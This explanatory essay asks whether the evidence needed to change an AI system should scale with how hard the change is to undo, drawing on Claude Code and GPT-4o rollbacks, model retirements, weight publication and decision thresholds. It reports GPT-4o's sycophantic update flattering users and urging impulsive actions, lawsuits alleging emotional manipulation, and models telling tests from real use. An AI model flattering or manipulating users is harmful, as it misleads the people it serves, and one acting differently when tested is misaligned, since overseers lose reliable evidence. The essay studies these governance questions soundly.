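# Should the Evidence Required to Change an AI System Depend on How Hard the Change Is to Undo?

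## The proposal and the terms it uses

Companies that develop AI systems change them constantly. They retrain models, reword the instructions those models run under, add and remove tools, and rewrite the internal policies that govern all of this. Any of these changes might do harm, so a developer usually wants some evidence that a change is a good idea before making it. One proposal is that the amount of evidence required should depend on how hard the change would be to undo. A developer could go ahead on fairly thin evidence if it could reverse the change in an afternoon, but would need a lot more for a change that nobody can undo.

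Two real decisions show the contrast. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, added a passage to the standing instructions of Claude Code, its programming assistant. It told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Broader tests after the release found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the passage on April 20.

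The other decision dates from August 2025, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the weights of two models for anyone to download. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model and modify it. If OpenAI had found a fault four days later, it could have published a corrected version, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that weights cannot be recalled once they are public. Under the proposal, the two companies would not have needed the same proof before going ahead.

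### What developers change

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights until the model produces useful output. In pre-training, the most expensive stage, the model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of data. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's post-training process. OpenAI first trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. The model then writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them on signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Changing the mix of signals changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI released five major updates of this sort to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in about a year.

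Users deal with a model's weights and also with its scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools, memory, filters and permissions. A system prompt is the plain-text part of the scaffold, containing standing instructions that the software supplies at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company uses its system prompt to give Claude current information and encourage certain behaviours, and revises it from time to time. A filter is a separate check that blocks certain inputs or outputs. Editing a prompt or a filter doesn't change the weights, which is much of the reason such edits are quick to make and undo.

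The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contained rules that neither users nor outside developers can override and defaults that they can. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives an example of each. Helping a user make a bomb is ruled out by a hard boundary, but a user who asks to be roasted should generally get a roast, despite a default policy against abuse.

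A safety default is a setting that affects safety and applies unless someone changes it, such as which requests a model refuses. Defaults matter because most people don't change them. When Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code in March 2026, users complained, and the company added notices explaining how to raise it. Most users still kept the lower setting.

In this proposal, a "change" is any alteration to a model's weights, its scaffold, or a policy that governs either.

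### How a change goes out, and how it comes back

Before release, a developer runs offline evaluations, which test the system on prepared questions or tasks without real users. In an A/B test, a small group of users gets the new version, everyone else keeps the old one, and the developer compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

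A staged rollout gives a change to a few users first and widens access as evidence comes in. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes starting with a few selected customers on a hosted service, where the developer can easily update or withdraw every running copy. This gives the developer time to look for faults and limits the harm from any that appear. Developers can also release model weights in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists researcher-only access as one step between a closed service and an open download.

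Some tests are gates, which block a change until the developer produces specified evidence. Other tests only provide information. In spring 2025, some of OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but the company used its measurements of hallucination (false information presented as fact) and deception mostly to track progress.

If a change turns out badly, the developer can try a rollback, which restores the earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI rolled out the update over a Thursday and Friday, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and patched the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours.

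Detection lag is the time between a harmful change taking effect and someone recognising the harm, in this case two or three days. Reversal cost is everything it takes to restore the earlier state, including money, time and lost trust. Residual harm is whatever harm remains once the old version is back. For example, the rollback would not restore the job of someone who quit that weekend because ChatGPT encouraged them.

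### What "stronger evidence" can mean

People who ask for stronger evidence may be asking for any of three things, and it helps to keep them apart.

"Evidence required" may refer to the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is insufficient. If the burden falls on whoever wants the change, the change does not go ahead while the question is unanswered. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), calls for the deployer who proposes a change to provide a statement of its risk or else the evidence that would settle it. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* similarly argues that developers should publish model weights only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. Placing the burden this way is contested. In environmental law, the precautionary principle holds that a lack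 of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying action to prevent serious or irreversible damage, and Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics is the precautionary principle helpful* calls the principle's reversal of the burden of proof its most controversial aspect.

Or they may mean the evidence threshold, which is how probable it must be that a change is good before the developer makes it. A developer could set the threshold at 60% or 99% without shifting the burden to the other side.

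Quality of evidence, by contrast, is how far a given test result should change anyone's opinion. Say a developer thinks a change has a 70% chance of being good, and runs a test that good changes pass 90% of the time. A pass raises that probability to only 78% if bad changes pass 60% of the time, but to 98% if they pass just 5% of the time. The pass would satisfy a developer who requires 95% only in the second case.

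Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its offline evaluations generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favorable test results and released the update. Requiring better scores on the same tests would probably not have revealed the sycophancy.

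*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) builds this separation into a procedure. The developer assigns each change to a risk tier before testing it. The tier determines how wide and how long the trial run is, what level of approval the change needs, and who may order a rollback. It may not alter what the test results mean.

### Three versions of the proposal

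In the weak version, a developer weighs reversibility alongside how bad the harm could be, how likely it is, who would suffer it and what good the change would do. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), for instance, ties the strength of evidence partly to the seriousness of the consequences, and someone who accepts the weak version would add reversibility as another factor. This version is hard to object to, but it settles very little, because a developer could accept it and still find reversibility outweighed every time.

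The proposal does at least exclude schemes in which reversibility plays no part. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes one such scheme, for AI systems that analyse data while their own software keeps changing. It sorts changes into six kinds according to how they could affect the system's decisions. A change to report formatting, for example, requires a proof that it cannot affect any decision, however long the change would take to undo.

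The more definite, graded version of the proposal raises the evidence threshold as changes get harder to undo. A prompt edit might need to be probably good, a retrained model very probably good, and a release of weights close to certainly good. How steeply the threshold should rise is a question for decision theory. People have applied the same idea to law. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, asks for a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) calls for evidence scaled to what a provider claims for its product, and would let providers test reversible safeguards while stronger evidence is still developing.

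Scaling the required evidence to how hard a change is to undo is easy to confuse with scaling it to the change's consequences. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* bases its tiers on consequences: rewording text is low-impact, changing how an agent retrieves memories is medium, and changing its access to sensitive data or financial operations is high. But a developer may be able to revoke an agent's access to a payment system in seconds. Taken literally, the graded version of the proposal would require little evidence for granting that access, unless undoing the change also means reversing the payments made in the meantime.

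The two-class version replaces the sliding scale with two categories. It comes from the 2015 letter to shareholders by Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon. Bezos called decisions that are "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible" one-way doors, and wanted them made "methodically, carefully, slowly, with great deliberation and consultation". He called most decisions two-way doors because they can be reversed, and said that individuals with good judgment, or small groups, should make them quickly.

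Bezos was mainly worried about too much caution. He thought large organisations drift into using the heavy process for every decision, which makes them slower and less inventive. He addresses the opposite mistake in a footnote, remarking that companies that habitually treat one-way doors as two-way doors go extinct before they get large. In the following year's letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he advised making most decisions with about 70% of the information one would like to have. The 70% refers to the share of information, not the chance of being right. He added that the organisation must be good at quickly recognising and correcting its bad decisions, a condition that people who borrow the metaphor can easily overlook.

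Turning this into a rule about AI takes some adaptation. Bezos was writing about how slowly to decide and who should decide, and only indirectly about evidence. His one-way doors are consequential as well as irreversible, so a trivial decision that nobody can reverse does not obviously count as one. The two-class version is simple, since a team only has to answer one question about each change. But its sharp cutoff can put two changes that are almost equally hard to undo into different classes, and a team in a hurry has a strong incentive to classify its own change as reversible.

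### The argument in four premises

The case for the graded and two-class versions rests on four premises:

1. Mistakes that a developer can undo cost less than mistakes it cannot undo.
2. Useful evidence will arrive in time to act on it.
3. Making the change is harder to undo than leaving things alone.
4. People can judge beforehand how reversible a change is.

**Reversible mistakes do less harm.** This premise is why a developer should be surer before making an irreversible change. It would be false if most of the damage happened before anyone reversed the change, or remained afterwards. A fault that reaches hundreds of millions of people for three days might do more harm than a permanent one that reaches few. *agent-risk* accounts for this by including the losses that build up before a stop when it measures the harm of stopping. The premise could also fail if many irreversible mistakes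 did little harm. Publishing the weights of a weak model is permanent, but its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, may be close to zero.

The proposal assumes that useful evidence will arrive in time. Delaying an irreversible change makes sense if the developer will learn something by waiting. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Requiring less evidence for reversible changes also depends on later evidence, because somebody has to notice a fault before they can reverse the change. The assumption would be false if evidence came too late or if the available tests could not produce it. Bengio and colleagues give some grounds for worry, writing that evidence about AI risks is slow to emerge and that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

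Even ordinary software faults can go unnoticed for a while. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code that was meant to clear old reasoning from an idle session once. A bug made it keep clearing the reasoning on every later turn, so the assistant seemed forgetful. Human and automated code review and several kinds of testing had missed the bug. User complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

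**The proposal assumes that making a change is harder to undo than leaving things alone.** Otherwise, there would be no reason to put the extra burden on the person who wants to act. The assumption would be false wherever inaction has lasting effects. If a safety filter has a hole in it, repairing it doesn't undo the harm people suffered while the developer gathered evidence for the repair. Some critics also see lasting harm in keeping weights private. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could create a "digital feudalism". Bengio and colleagues observe that governments can entrench measures that don't work by acting too early, and can leave society open to serious harm by waiting for conclusive data.

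The proposal assumes that people can judge, before making a change, how hard it will be to undo. A developer who learns this only when trying to reverse the change can't use it to decide how much evidence to require. The assumption would be false if changes that looked easy to undo regularly proved hard, perhaps because customers had built on them or the staff who understood the old version had left. It would also be false if changes that seemed permanent often proved easy to undo.

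A developer can check in advance how hard a change would be to undo. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions keep the ability to revise their choices about AI, counts a tested migration to another system, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise as good evidence that an institution can still change course. A list of alternative suppliers, or a contractual right to leave, is weaker evidence. By the same reasoning, a developer that has rehearsed a rollback knows more about how hard the change is to undo than one that has only kept the old version.

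The two-class version of the proposal only requires judging correctly whether a change is easy or hard to undo. The graded version requires at least a rough estimate of how hard it would be to undo, made before anyone has had to do so.

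## What makes a change hard to undo

Undoing a change to an AI system can mean getting the old model, prompt or setting running again, or it can mean removing the effects the change had while it was live. A developer has to decide which is meant before estimating how hard the change would be to undo. A rollback restores the old version, often perfectly, because the stored copy hasn't changed, but it can leave the effects in place. If an assistant with a faulty update emails a client's confidential figures to a competitor, the developer can bring back last week's assistant within the hour, but the competitor will still have the figures.

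### A definition that excludes something

Strictly speaking, nothing is reversible, as Sunstein (2008) concedes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Time runs one way, so in his example, someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working has lost those hours for good. By that standard, a prompt edit that lasted four days is as irreversible as a release of weights, and the proposal would require the same evidence for both.

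*The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible". In the thermodynamic sense, almost everything that happens is irreversible, including a cup of tea going cold. In the economic sense, how hard that is to reverse depends on what another hot cup costs.

Sunstein replies that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it. A government that builds a highway in May can remove it later, but it can never use the land differently for that May. People who worry about irreversible environmental harm mean only large changes for the worse that are permanent or nearly so.

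Pols and Romijn (2013) argue in *Irreversible Social Change* that a useful definition of irreversibility must not count every change as irreversible just because time passes, or as reversible just because people with unlimited time and money could undo almost anything. They propose asking for whom the change is irreversible. When Tanzania leased farmland to foreign investors for 99 years, the country could expect to get the land back eventually, but the farmers who had worked it could not.

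Whether a change counts as irreversible also depends on the period considered. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 scientific articles that relied on these terms and found that about three quarters never defined them. Some authors used "irreversible" for changes that can never be reversed, such as extinction, while others used it for changes that would take longer to reverse than the decades or centuries that concern people.

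For AI systems, then, a workable definition has to name a party and a period. A change is reversible for that party, within that period, to the extent that the party can bring back what mattered about the earlier state using resources it can spare. Pols and Romijn are stricter about what counts as irreversible. They require that the effects outlast the affected party, that there be no means of undoing them, and that something without a substitute be lost (or something without an equivalent be created). Their definition is too lenient for a rule about evidence, because a company could spend two years and most of its money undoing a mistake that would still count as reversible.

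The phrase "to the extent" reflects the fact that reversibility comes in degrees. Sunstein suggests that it is usually more useful to ask how much reversal would cost, and he notes that people can restore even lost forests if they spend enough. This complicates the two-class version of the proposal, which has to separate reversible changes from irreversible ones. A company can still use two classes for convenience, but it will have to choose where to draw the line.

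### What a developer has to estimate

How hard a change is to undo depends on four quantities: the resources needed to reverse it, the time needed to restore the old version, the delay before a problem is detected, and the harm that remains after reversal. Time is one of the resources, but it is listed separately because a harmful change keeps doing harm until the old version is back.

A simplified formula shows how they combine. Suppose a bad change does *h* units of harm a day. Someone recognises the harm after *D* days and restoring the old version takes another *T* days. Call the other costs of reversal *C* and the residual harm *R*. The total loss is then:

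*h* × (*D* + *T*) + *C* + *R*

Suppose the change does 10 units of harm a day, people take 20 days to notice, the rollback takes one day, and *C* and *R* are 5 and 15. The total is 230. An instant rollback would save only 10 units, while halving the detection lag would save 100. Developers who advertise fast rollbacks are describing *T*, which matters little in this example. *R* also tends to grow with delay, since a change that stays live longer has more chances to do permanent harm.

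Severity and scale are separate from how hard a change is to undo. Severity is how badly the change hurts each person and scale is how many people it hurts, so together they largely determine *h*. Duration is how long the harm lasts, which depends partly on whether anyone acts. A bad default can stay in place for years even though an engineer could fix it in a minute. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but, as Sunstein remarks, doesn't call for special precautions. Knowing that a change is permanent is therefore not enough for a developer to decide how much evidence to ask for.

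Reversal cost is the easiest of the four to underestimate, because part of it is people's reluctance to reverse the change. Sunstein discusses a 1989 ruling by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, in a case about a government project that threatened a pristine area. Breyer was concerned that officials who start building before studying the environmental effects will be less willing to stop once the project is nearly finished. A team that has spent a year on a product launch could easily become reluctant to turn the product off, even if the off switch works perfectly.

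### Lost options and irreplaceable things

Sunstein thinks that people who call environmental harm irreversible have two ideas in mind. One is the loss of an option, which he illustrates with an example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. An authority must choose whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. If it preserves the forest this year, it can still log next year, when it may know more about what the forest is worth. Logging now gives up that choice, so Arrow and Fisher would reduce the expected benefits of logging to account for the loss. Economists apply the same reasoning to ordinary business spending, such as money a factory puts into advertising and can't get back.

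The other idea is the loss of something with no substitute. For people who mourn an extinct species, a cheque for its market value would not replace what they lost. Sunstein adds that irreplaceable things are not infinitely valuable, since people will give up only a limited amount to protect them. Pols and Romijn distinguish compensation from substitution. A loaf of bread might compensate someone for losing a glass of water, but it can't serve the same purpose.

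A decision about an AI system can close off an option without destroying anything. After a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone has the model, including the developer, but the developer can no longer withdraw it. Deleting the only copy of a model's weights also closes off an option, and it destroys something that may have no substitute.

The proposal is a rule about how much evidence to gather before acting, so it relies mainly on the idea of a lost option. Options are valuable when evidence is still to come, so losing one is a reason to gather more evidence first. Destroying something unique, however, is bad regardless of how much anyone knew beforehand. Sunstein says that the option idea supports giving something up to keep flexibility, whereas no particular policy follows from the idea of irreplaceable goods.

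Irreplaceability still matters when a developer estimates residual harm. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes some losses as irreparable because nothing can restore the earlier state, or because the available remedies are not enough. For example, a developer that refunds a user's subscription after a harmful conversation should not record the harm as undone.

### Eight changes compared

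Here are rough ratings for eight kinds of change, assuming each has turned out badly and the developer wants to undo it. They are judgements about a typical case at a large AI company.

| Change | Reversal cost | Time to restore | Detection lag | Residual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | Low | Minutes to hours | Days | Usually low |
| Filter setting | Low | Minutes to hours | Short if too strict, long if too loose | Low if too strict, possibly high if too loose |
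| New tool permission | Low | Minutes | Hours to months | Low to very high |
| Post-training update | Medium | About a day, if the old version is ready | Days to weeks | Low to high |
| Stored user memory | Medium to high | Hours with a good backup, otherwise perhaps never | Weeks or more | Medium |
| Model retirement | Medium, and higher when users are attached | Days, if the weights exist | Short | Medium |
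| Deletion of weights | Restoration impossible | Never | Possibly years | Low to high |
| Publication of weights | Restoration impossible | Never | Possibly long | Near zero to very high |

When a prompt or filter needs to be undone, most of the delay is likely to be the time it takes to notice the problem, as it probably was in the four days that Anthropic's word limit stayed in Claude Code. It is easier to notice that a filter is blocking harmless requests than that it is letting through dangerous instructions, because users complain about being blocked, but a user who wanted the instructions has no reason to report receiving them.

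Tool permissions show most clearly why restoring the artefact is not enough, since revoking a permission doesn't reverse what an agent has already done with it. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, gives the example of a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade, whose financial consequences spread through institutions that have no "undo" command. A permission to read public web pages would rate low on residual harm and a permission to move money could rate very high, though both take a few seconds to revoke.

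Post-training updates are harder to reverse because the developer has to restore a whole model. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 took a day because the company still had the previous version. Retraining that version would have taken much longer.

Some assistants store facts about a user in memory and consult them in later conversations. If a faulty update writes false facts into those records, restoring the old software does not remove them. The developer could restore last month's records from a backup, but that would also erase everything accurate the assistant had stored since. Users may not notice a false memory for weeks, because it affects only the conversations where it comes up.

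Deleting a model's weights and publishing them are both rated "never". Deletion leaves no copy to restore. The developer could train a replacement, but because training involves random choices, even the same data would not normally produce an identical model. Publication can't be undone because there are too many copies, held by people the developer can't identify. The ratings for residual harm start low because either change can do little harm, as when a developer deletes a model that nobody will ever want again or publishes one that adds nothing to what is already available.

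### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Model retirement would look like an easy change to undo if the weights were all that mattered. OpenAI's attempts to retire GPT-4o suggest otherwise.

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, the day it released GPT-5. Users objected at once. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. GPT-4o was back within days, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report on the campaign to save it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers got it back.

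So the withdrawal was easy to reverse, but reversing the launch fifteen months later proved hard. By then people had built work around GPT-4o, and some had come to treat it as a companion. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

Pan argues in *The Cost of Reversal*, an essay on software engineering, that switching off an AI feature doesn't normally return users to their old routine. Someone who has let an assistant draft their emails for three months, for example, has lost the habit of writing a first sentence. Pan offers this as an engineer's argument, without measurements, but a company could get some by briefly switching a feature off for a small group and counting the complaints and cancellations. It could then estimate how hard the feature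 would be to remove before it needed to remove it.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that GPT-4o's training had made it flatter users and mirror their emotions, and that the campaign to keep it was a symptom of this. This can't fully explain users' attachment to the model, since plenty of them wanted it for ordinary work. But if the critic is even partly right, a fault can make users resist its removal, and a developer should be particularly wary of calling a change reversible when its likely fault is that people will like it too much.

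OpenAI handled the second withdrawal differently, announcing on January 29, 2026, that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. Its reasons were that it had improved the personality and creative abilities of newer models in response to the earlier complaints, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using the model in their custom assistants until April 3. Outside developers could still use it through the API, which lets other software call a model.

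The 0.1% figure doesn't establish that few people would miss GPT-4o. Most people leave defaults alone, and a petition that 量子位 describes objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. But the visible opposition was modest for a product of ChatGPT's size, and this time OpenAI did not back down. The main petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures by October 2026, and about thirty people attended a vigil outside OpenAI's office in February.

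Removing a model also affects outside developers. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave notice on October 14, 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from the API three months later, and a thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum gives the same date. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further for their own purposes, will stop working that day. OpenAI can reverse the decision as long as it keeps the weights, but a customer who has spent a year refining a fine-tuned version can't. Pols and Romijn make the same point about the Tanzanian farmers.

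Retiring the model also can't repair harm it has already done. According to 量子位, families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits that November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. If those allegations are true, the injuries are residual harm.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

A developer can sometimes make a change easier to undo before making it. 量子位 reports that in November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of models it had used extensively inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights allows the company to reverse a model's retirement, which would otherwise be permanent.

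Anthropic pays to store some files and protect them from theft, which buys it an option in Sunstein's sense. It can revive an old model if it later learns that researchers need it or that customers depended on it more than anyone realised. Under the graded version of the proposal, the company could retire a model on less evidence than it would need to delete one. Paying users could still use Claude Opus 3 after Anthropic retired it in January 2026.

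The promise would lapse if the company closed. The company could also change its policy and delete the files, and no later change of policy would bring them back. Running stored weights also requires suitable hardware and compatible software, so reviving an old model is worth rehearsing, like any other rollback.

Preserving a model does little for users unless the company decides to make it available again. In July 2026 a coalition of GPT-4o supporters, led by an Austrian digital-rights group, therefore called on OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. 量子位 reported in October that OpenAI had not responded. A promise not to delete the weights would leave OpenAI free to decide later what to do with the model. Publication would let users undo the retirement themselves, but nobody could withdraw the model again, whatever faults people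 later found in it.

### Outputs that return as training data

A rollback can also leave a model's influence on later models in place. OpenAI trains new models partly on ideal responses, and existing models write some of them. Suppose a faulty version writes a few thousand of these responses before anyone notices. The developer restores the previous version and users stop seeing the problem, but the responses are still in the training set, and the next model may learn from them.

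User ratings could carry a fault forward in the same way. If people gave a flattering model many thumbs-up, those ratings would still reward flattery after the developer rolled the model back. A new model trained on them may learn to flatter too.

The effect of training on a faulty model's outputs would depend on how many there are, how heavily training relies on them, and whether the fault is visible in the text. A few slightly fawning responses among millions might have no effect, but the same few could have more in a small, carefully chosen set. A developer that records which version of a model produced each item can remove the faulty version's data as part of a rollback. If it has already trained another model on that data, it may have to retrain that model as well.

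An AI developer has little control over a model's answers once users have posted them online. People copy the answers into web pages, code and documents, usually without saying which version of the model wrote them, and any company that collects training data from the web may pick them up. The longer a fault in the model goes undetected, the more faulty text spreads before anyone knows to look for it.

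## How the cost of a mistake sets the evidence required

Suppose a developer thinks a change has probability *p* of being good. Adopting a good change gains *G* compared with keeping the old version, and adopting a bad one loses *L*. The developer comes out ahead on average when:

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

Rearranging this gives the evidence threshold:

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If a bad change would lose as much as a good one would gain, the threshold is a 50% chance that the change is good. If a bad change would lose nine times as much, the threshold is 90%.

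*G* includes any harm that the change would stop. If the old version has a fault that hurts people every week, a repair has a large *G* and needs less evidence. *L* is the total loss from a bad change, calculated as before, so a change that is easy to undo usually has a smaller *L*.

### A worked example

Suppose a change would stay in place for 50 weeks, until a new version replaces it. A good change would gain 1 unit of value a week, or 50 in total, while a bad one would lose 4 units a week. The evidence required before making the change depends on what the developer can do if it turns out to be bad.

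| If the change is bad | Loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo it | 200 | 200/250 = 0.80 |
| The developer notices and removes it within 2 weeks, at a cost of 2 | 10 | 10/60 ≈ 0.17 |
| The developer takes 25 weeks to notice and remove it, at a cost of 2 | 102 | 102/152 ≈ 0.67 |
| All 200 units of harm fall in the first week, and removal costs 2 | 202 | 202/252 ≈ 0.80 |

A quick, easy rollback lowers the threshold from 80% to 17%. But if the harm goes unnoticed for half the period, the threshold rises most of the way back to 80%, even though the rollback works just as well. If all the harm happens in the first week, being able to undo the change does not help.

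Reversibility therefore matters here only because it reduces the expected loss, so an irreversible change can need less evidence than a reversible one. Say a company wants to permanently delete old test logs. Deleting them would save 1 unit in storage but lose 1 unit if someone turned out to need them. The threshold is 50%, below the 67% for the reversible change with the 25-week lag. A rule based only on how hard each change is to undo would wrongly require more evidence for the deletion.

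High stakes don't automatically raise the threshold either. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, points out that multiplying the benefits and harms by the same number doesn't change which is larger. An irreversible change that could do enormous harm might still have a threshold of 50% if it could do as much good.

The table makes reversible changes look slightly better than they are, because it assumes that the developer never removes a good change by mistake. Suppose the monitoring that catches bad changes within two weeks also raises a false alarm for half the good ones. Those would gain 2 units before removal and lose 2 when removed, for a net gain of zero. The average gain from a good change would then drop from 50 to 25, and the threshold would rise from 17% to 29%. The formula also leaves out whatever the developer might gain by waiting to learn more, because it only compares adopting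 the change now with never adopting it.

### From a probability to a demand for evidence

How good a test must be to bring a developer to a threshold of 80% confidence depends on what the developer believed before the test.

It is easier to work this out with odds. A probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1, and the rule above amounts to adopting the change when the odds that it is good exceed *L*/*G*. Bayes' rule says how evidence should alter the odds: multiply the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a good change would produce that result than a bad one. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, combines the two steps for an authority deciding whether to prohibit something. The equivalent for a developer deciding whether to adopt a change is:

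likelihood ratio > (*L* / *G*) × (prior odds that the change is bad)

If the developer starts out thinking a change is equally likely to be good or bad, the irreversible change in the example needs a test result with a likelihood ratio above 4. With the 25-week lag, it needs a ratio of about 2. If the developer can remove a bad change within two weeks, it needs only a ratio above 0.2, so the developer could go ahead even after a moderately bad test result.

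Now suppose the developer starts at 70%, so the irreversible change needs a ratio of about 1.7. In the earlier example, 90% of good changes pass the test. If 60% of bad changes also pass, a pass has a ratio of 1.5, which isn't quite enough. If only 5% of bad changes pass, the ratio is 18, which is more than enough.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this to safety tests in which evaluators try to provoke a model into harmful answers. Suppose an unacceptable model would give a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one to 1 in 2,000. If the model answers all 520 prompts in a test harmlessly, the odds that it is acceptable improve by a factor of only about 1.3, because both kinds of model would probably pass. By Kaur's formula, reaching the factor of 4 in the example would take about 2,770 harmless answers.

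Kaur also considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That regulator would need 915 clean answers if an unacceptable model fails 1 prompt in 100, 9,204 if it fails 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it fails 1 in 10,000. All of these figures assume that the prompts are roughly independent, and prompts written from the same few templates aren't. The same number of clean answers is weaker evidence against a rarer harm, which is a problem because some of the worst harms may also be among the rarest.

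Besides adding prompts, evaluators can get better evidence by using tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of attackers can get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is safe increase ninefold. Five separate failures by a team that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones would provide slightly less evidence than that. The second team's high success rate does little to identify unsafe models because the team succeeds almost as often against safe ones.

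Developers often have to judge an update to a model that already works well. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a new version that matches or beats the safety scores of two earlier versions, both of which people have used safely for over a year. Whether this shows that the new version is also safe depends on how well the tests represent real use. The earlier versions' record can justify high initial confidence that the new one is safe, but matching their scores adds little if a bad update would have matched them too. For instance, OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well on the company's tests.

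### Who should set the threshold

Philosophers were arguing about this long before there were AI models to release. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, observes that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this decision should depend on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but could be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of doing science.

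Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) credits the term to the philosopher Carl Hempel.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, in which case any single verdict on the batch will be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey thought the laboratory should report the probability that the vaccine is safe and let the doctor and the vet each decide what to do.

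An evaluator who advises an AI developer is in much the same position as the laboratory. The developer might be deciding whether to offer a model through a service it can switch off, and whether to publish the weights. A report that the model "passed" would be hard to use for either decision, because the developer doesn't know what threshold the evaluator had in mind. On Jeffrey's view, the evaluator should report the strength of the evidence and leave the threshold to whoever makes each decision. A likelihood ratio would be more useful than a probability, since people who disagree about the prior can still use the same ratio.

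Evaluators would have to publish more than many do now. Kaur found only one result in nine public documents about frontier models that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Kaur wants evaluators to report both numbers, along with how often their method produces harmful output from unsafe models and from acceptable ones. If they also apply a threshold, they should state the prior and the costs of mistakes they used to set it.

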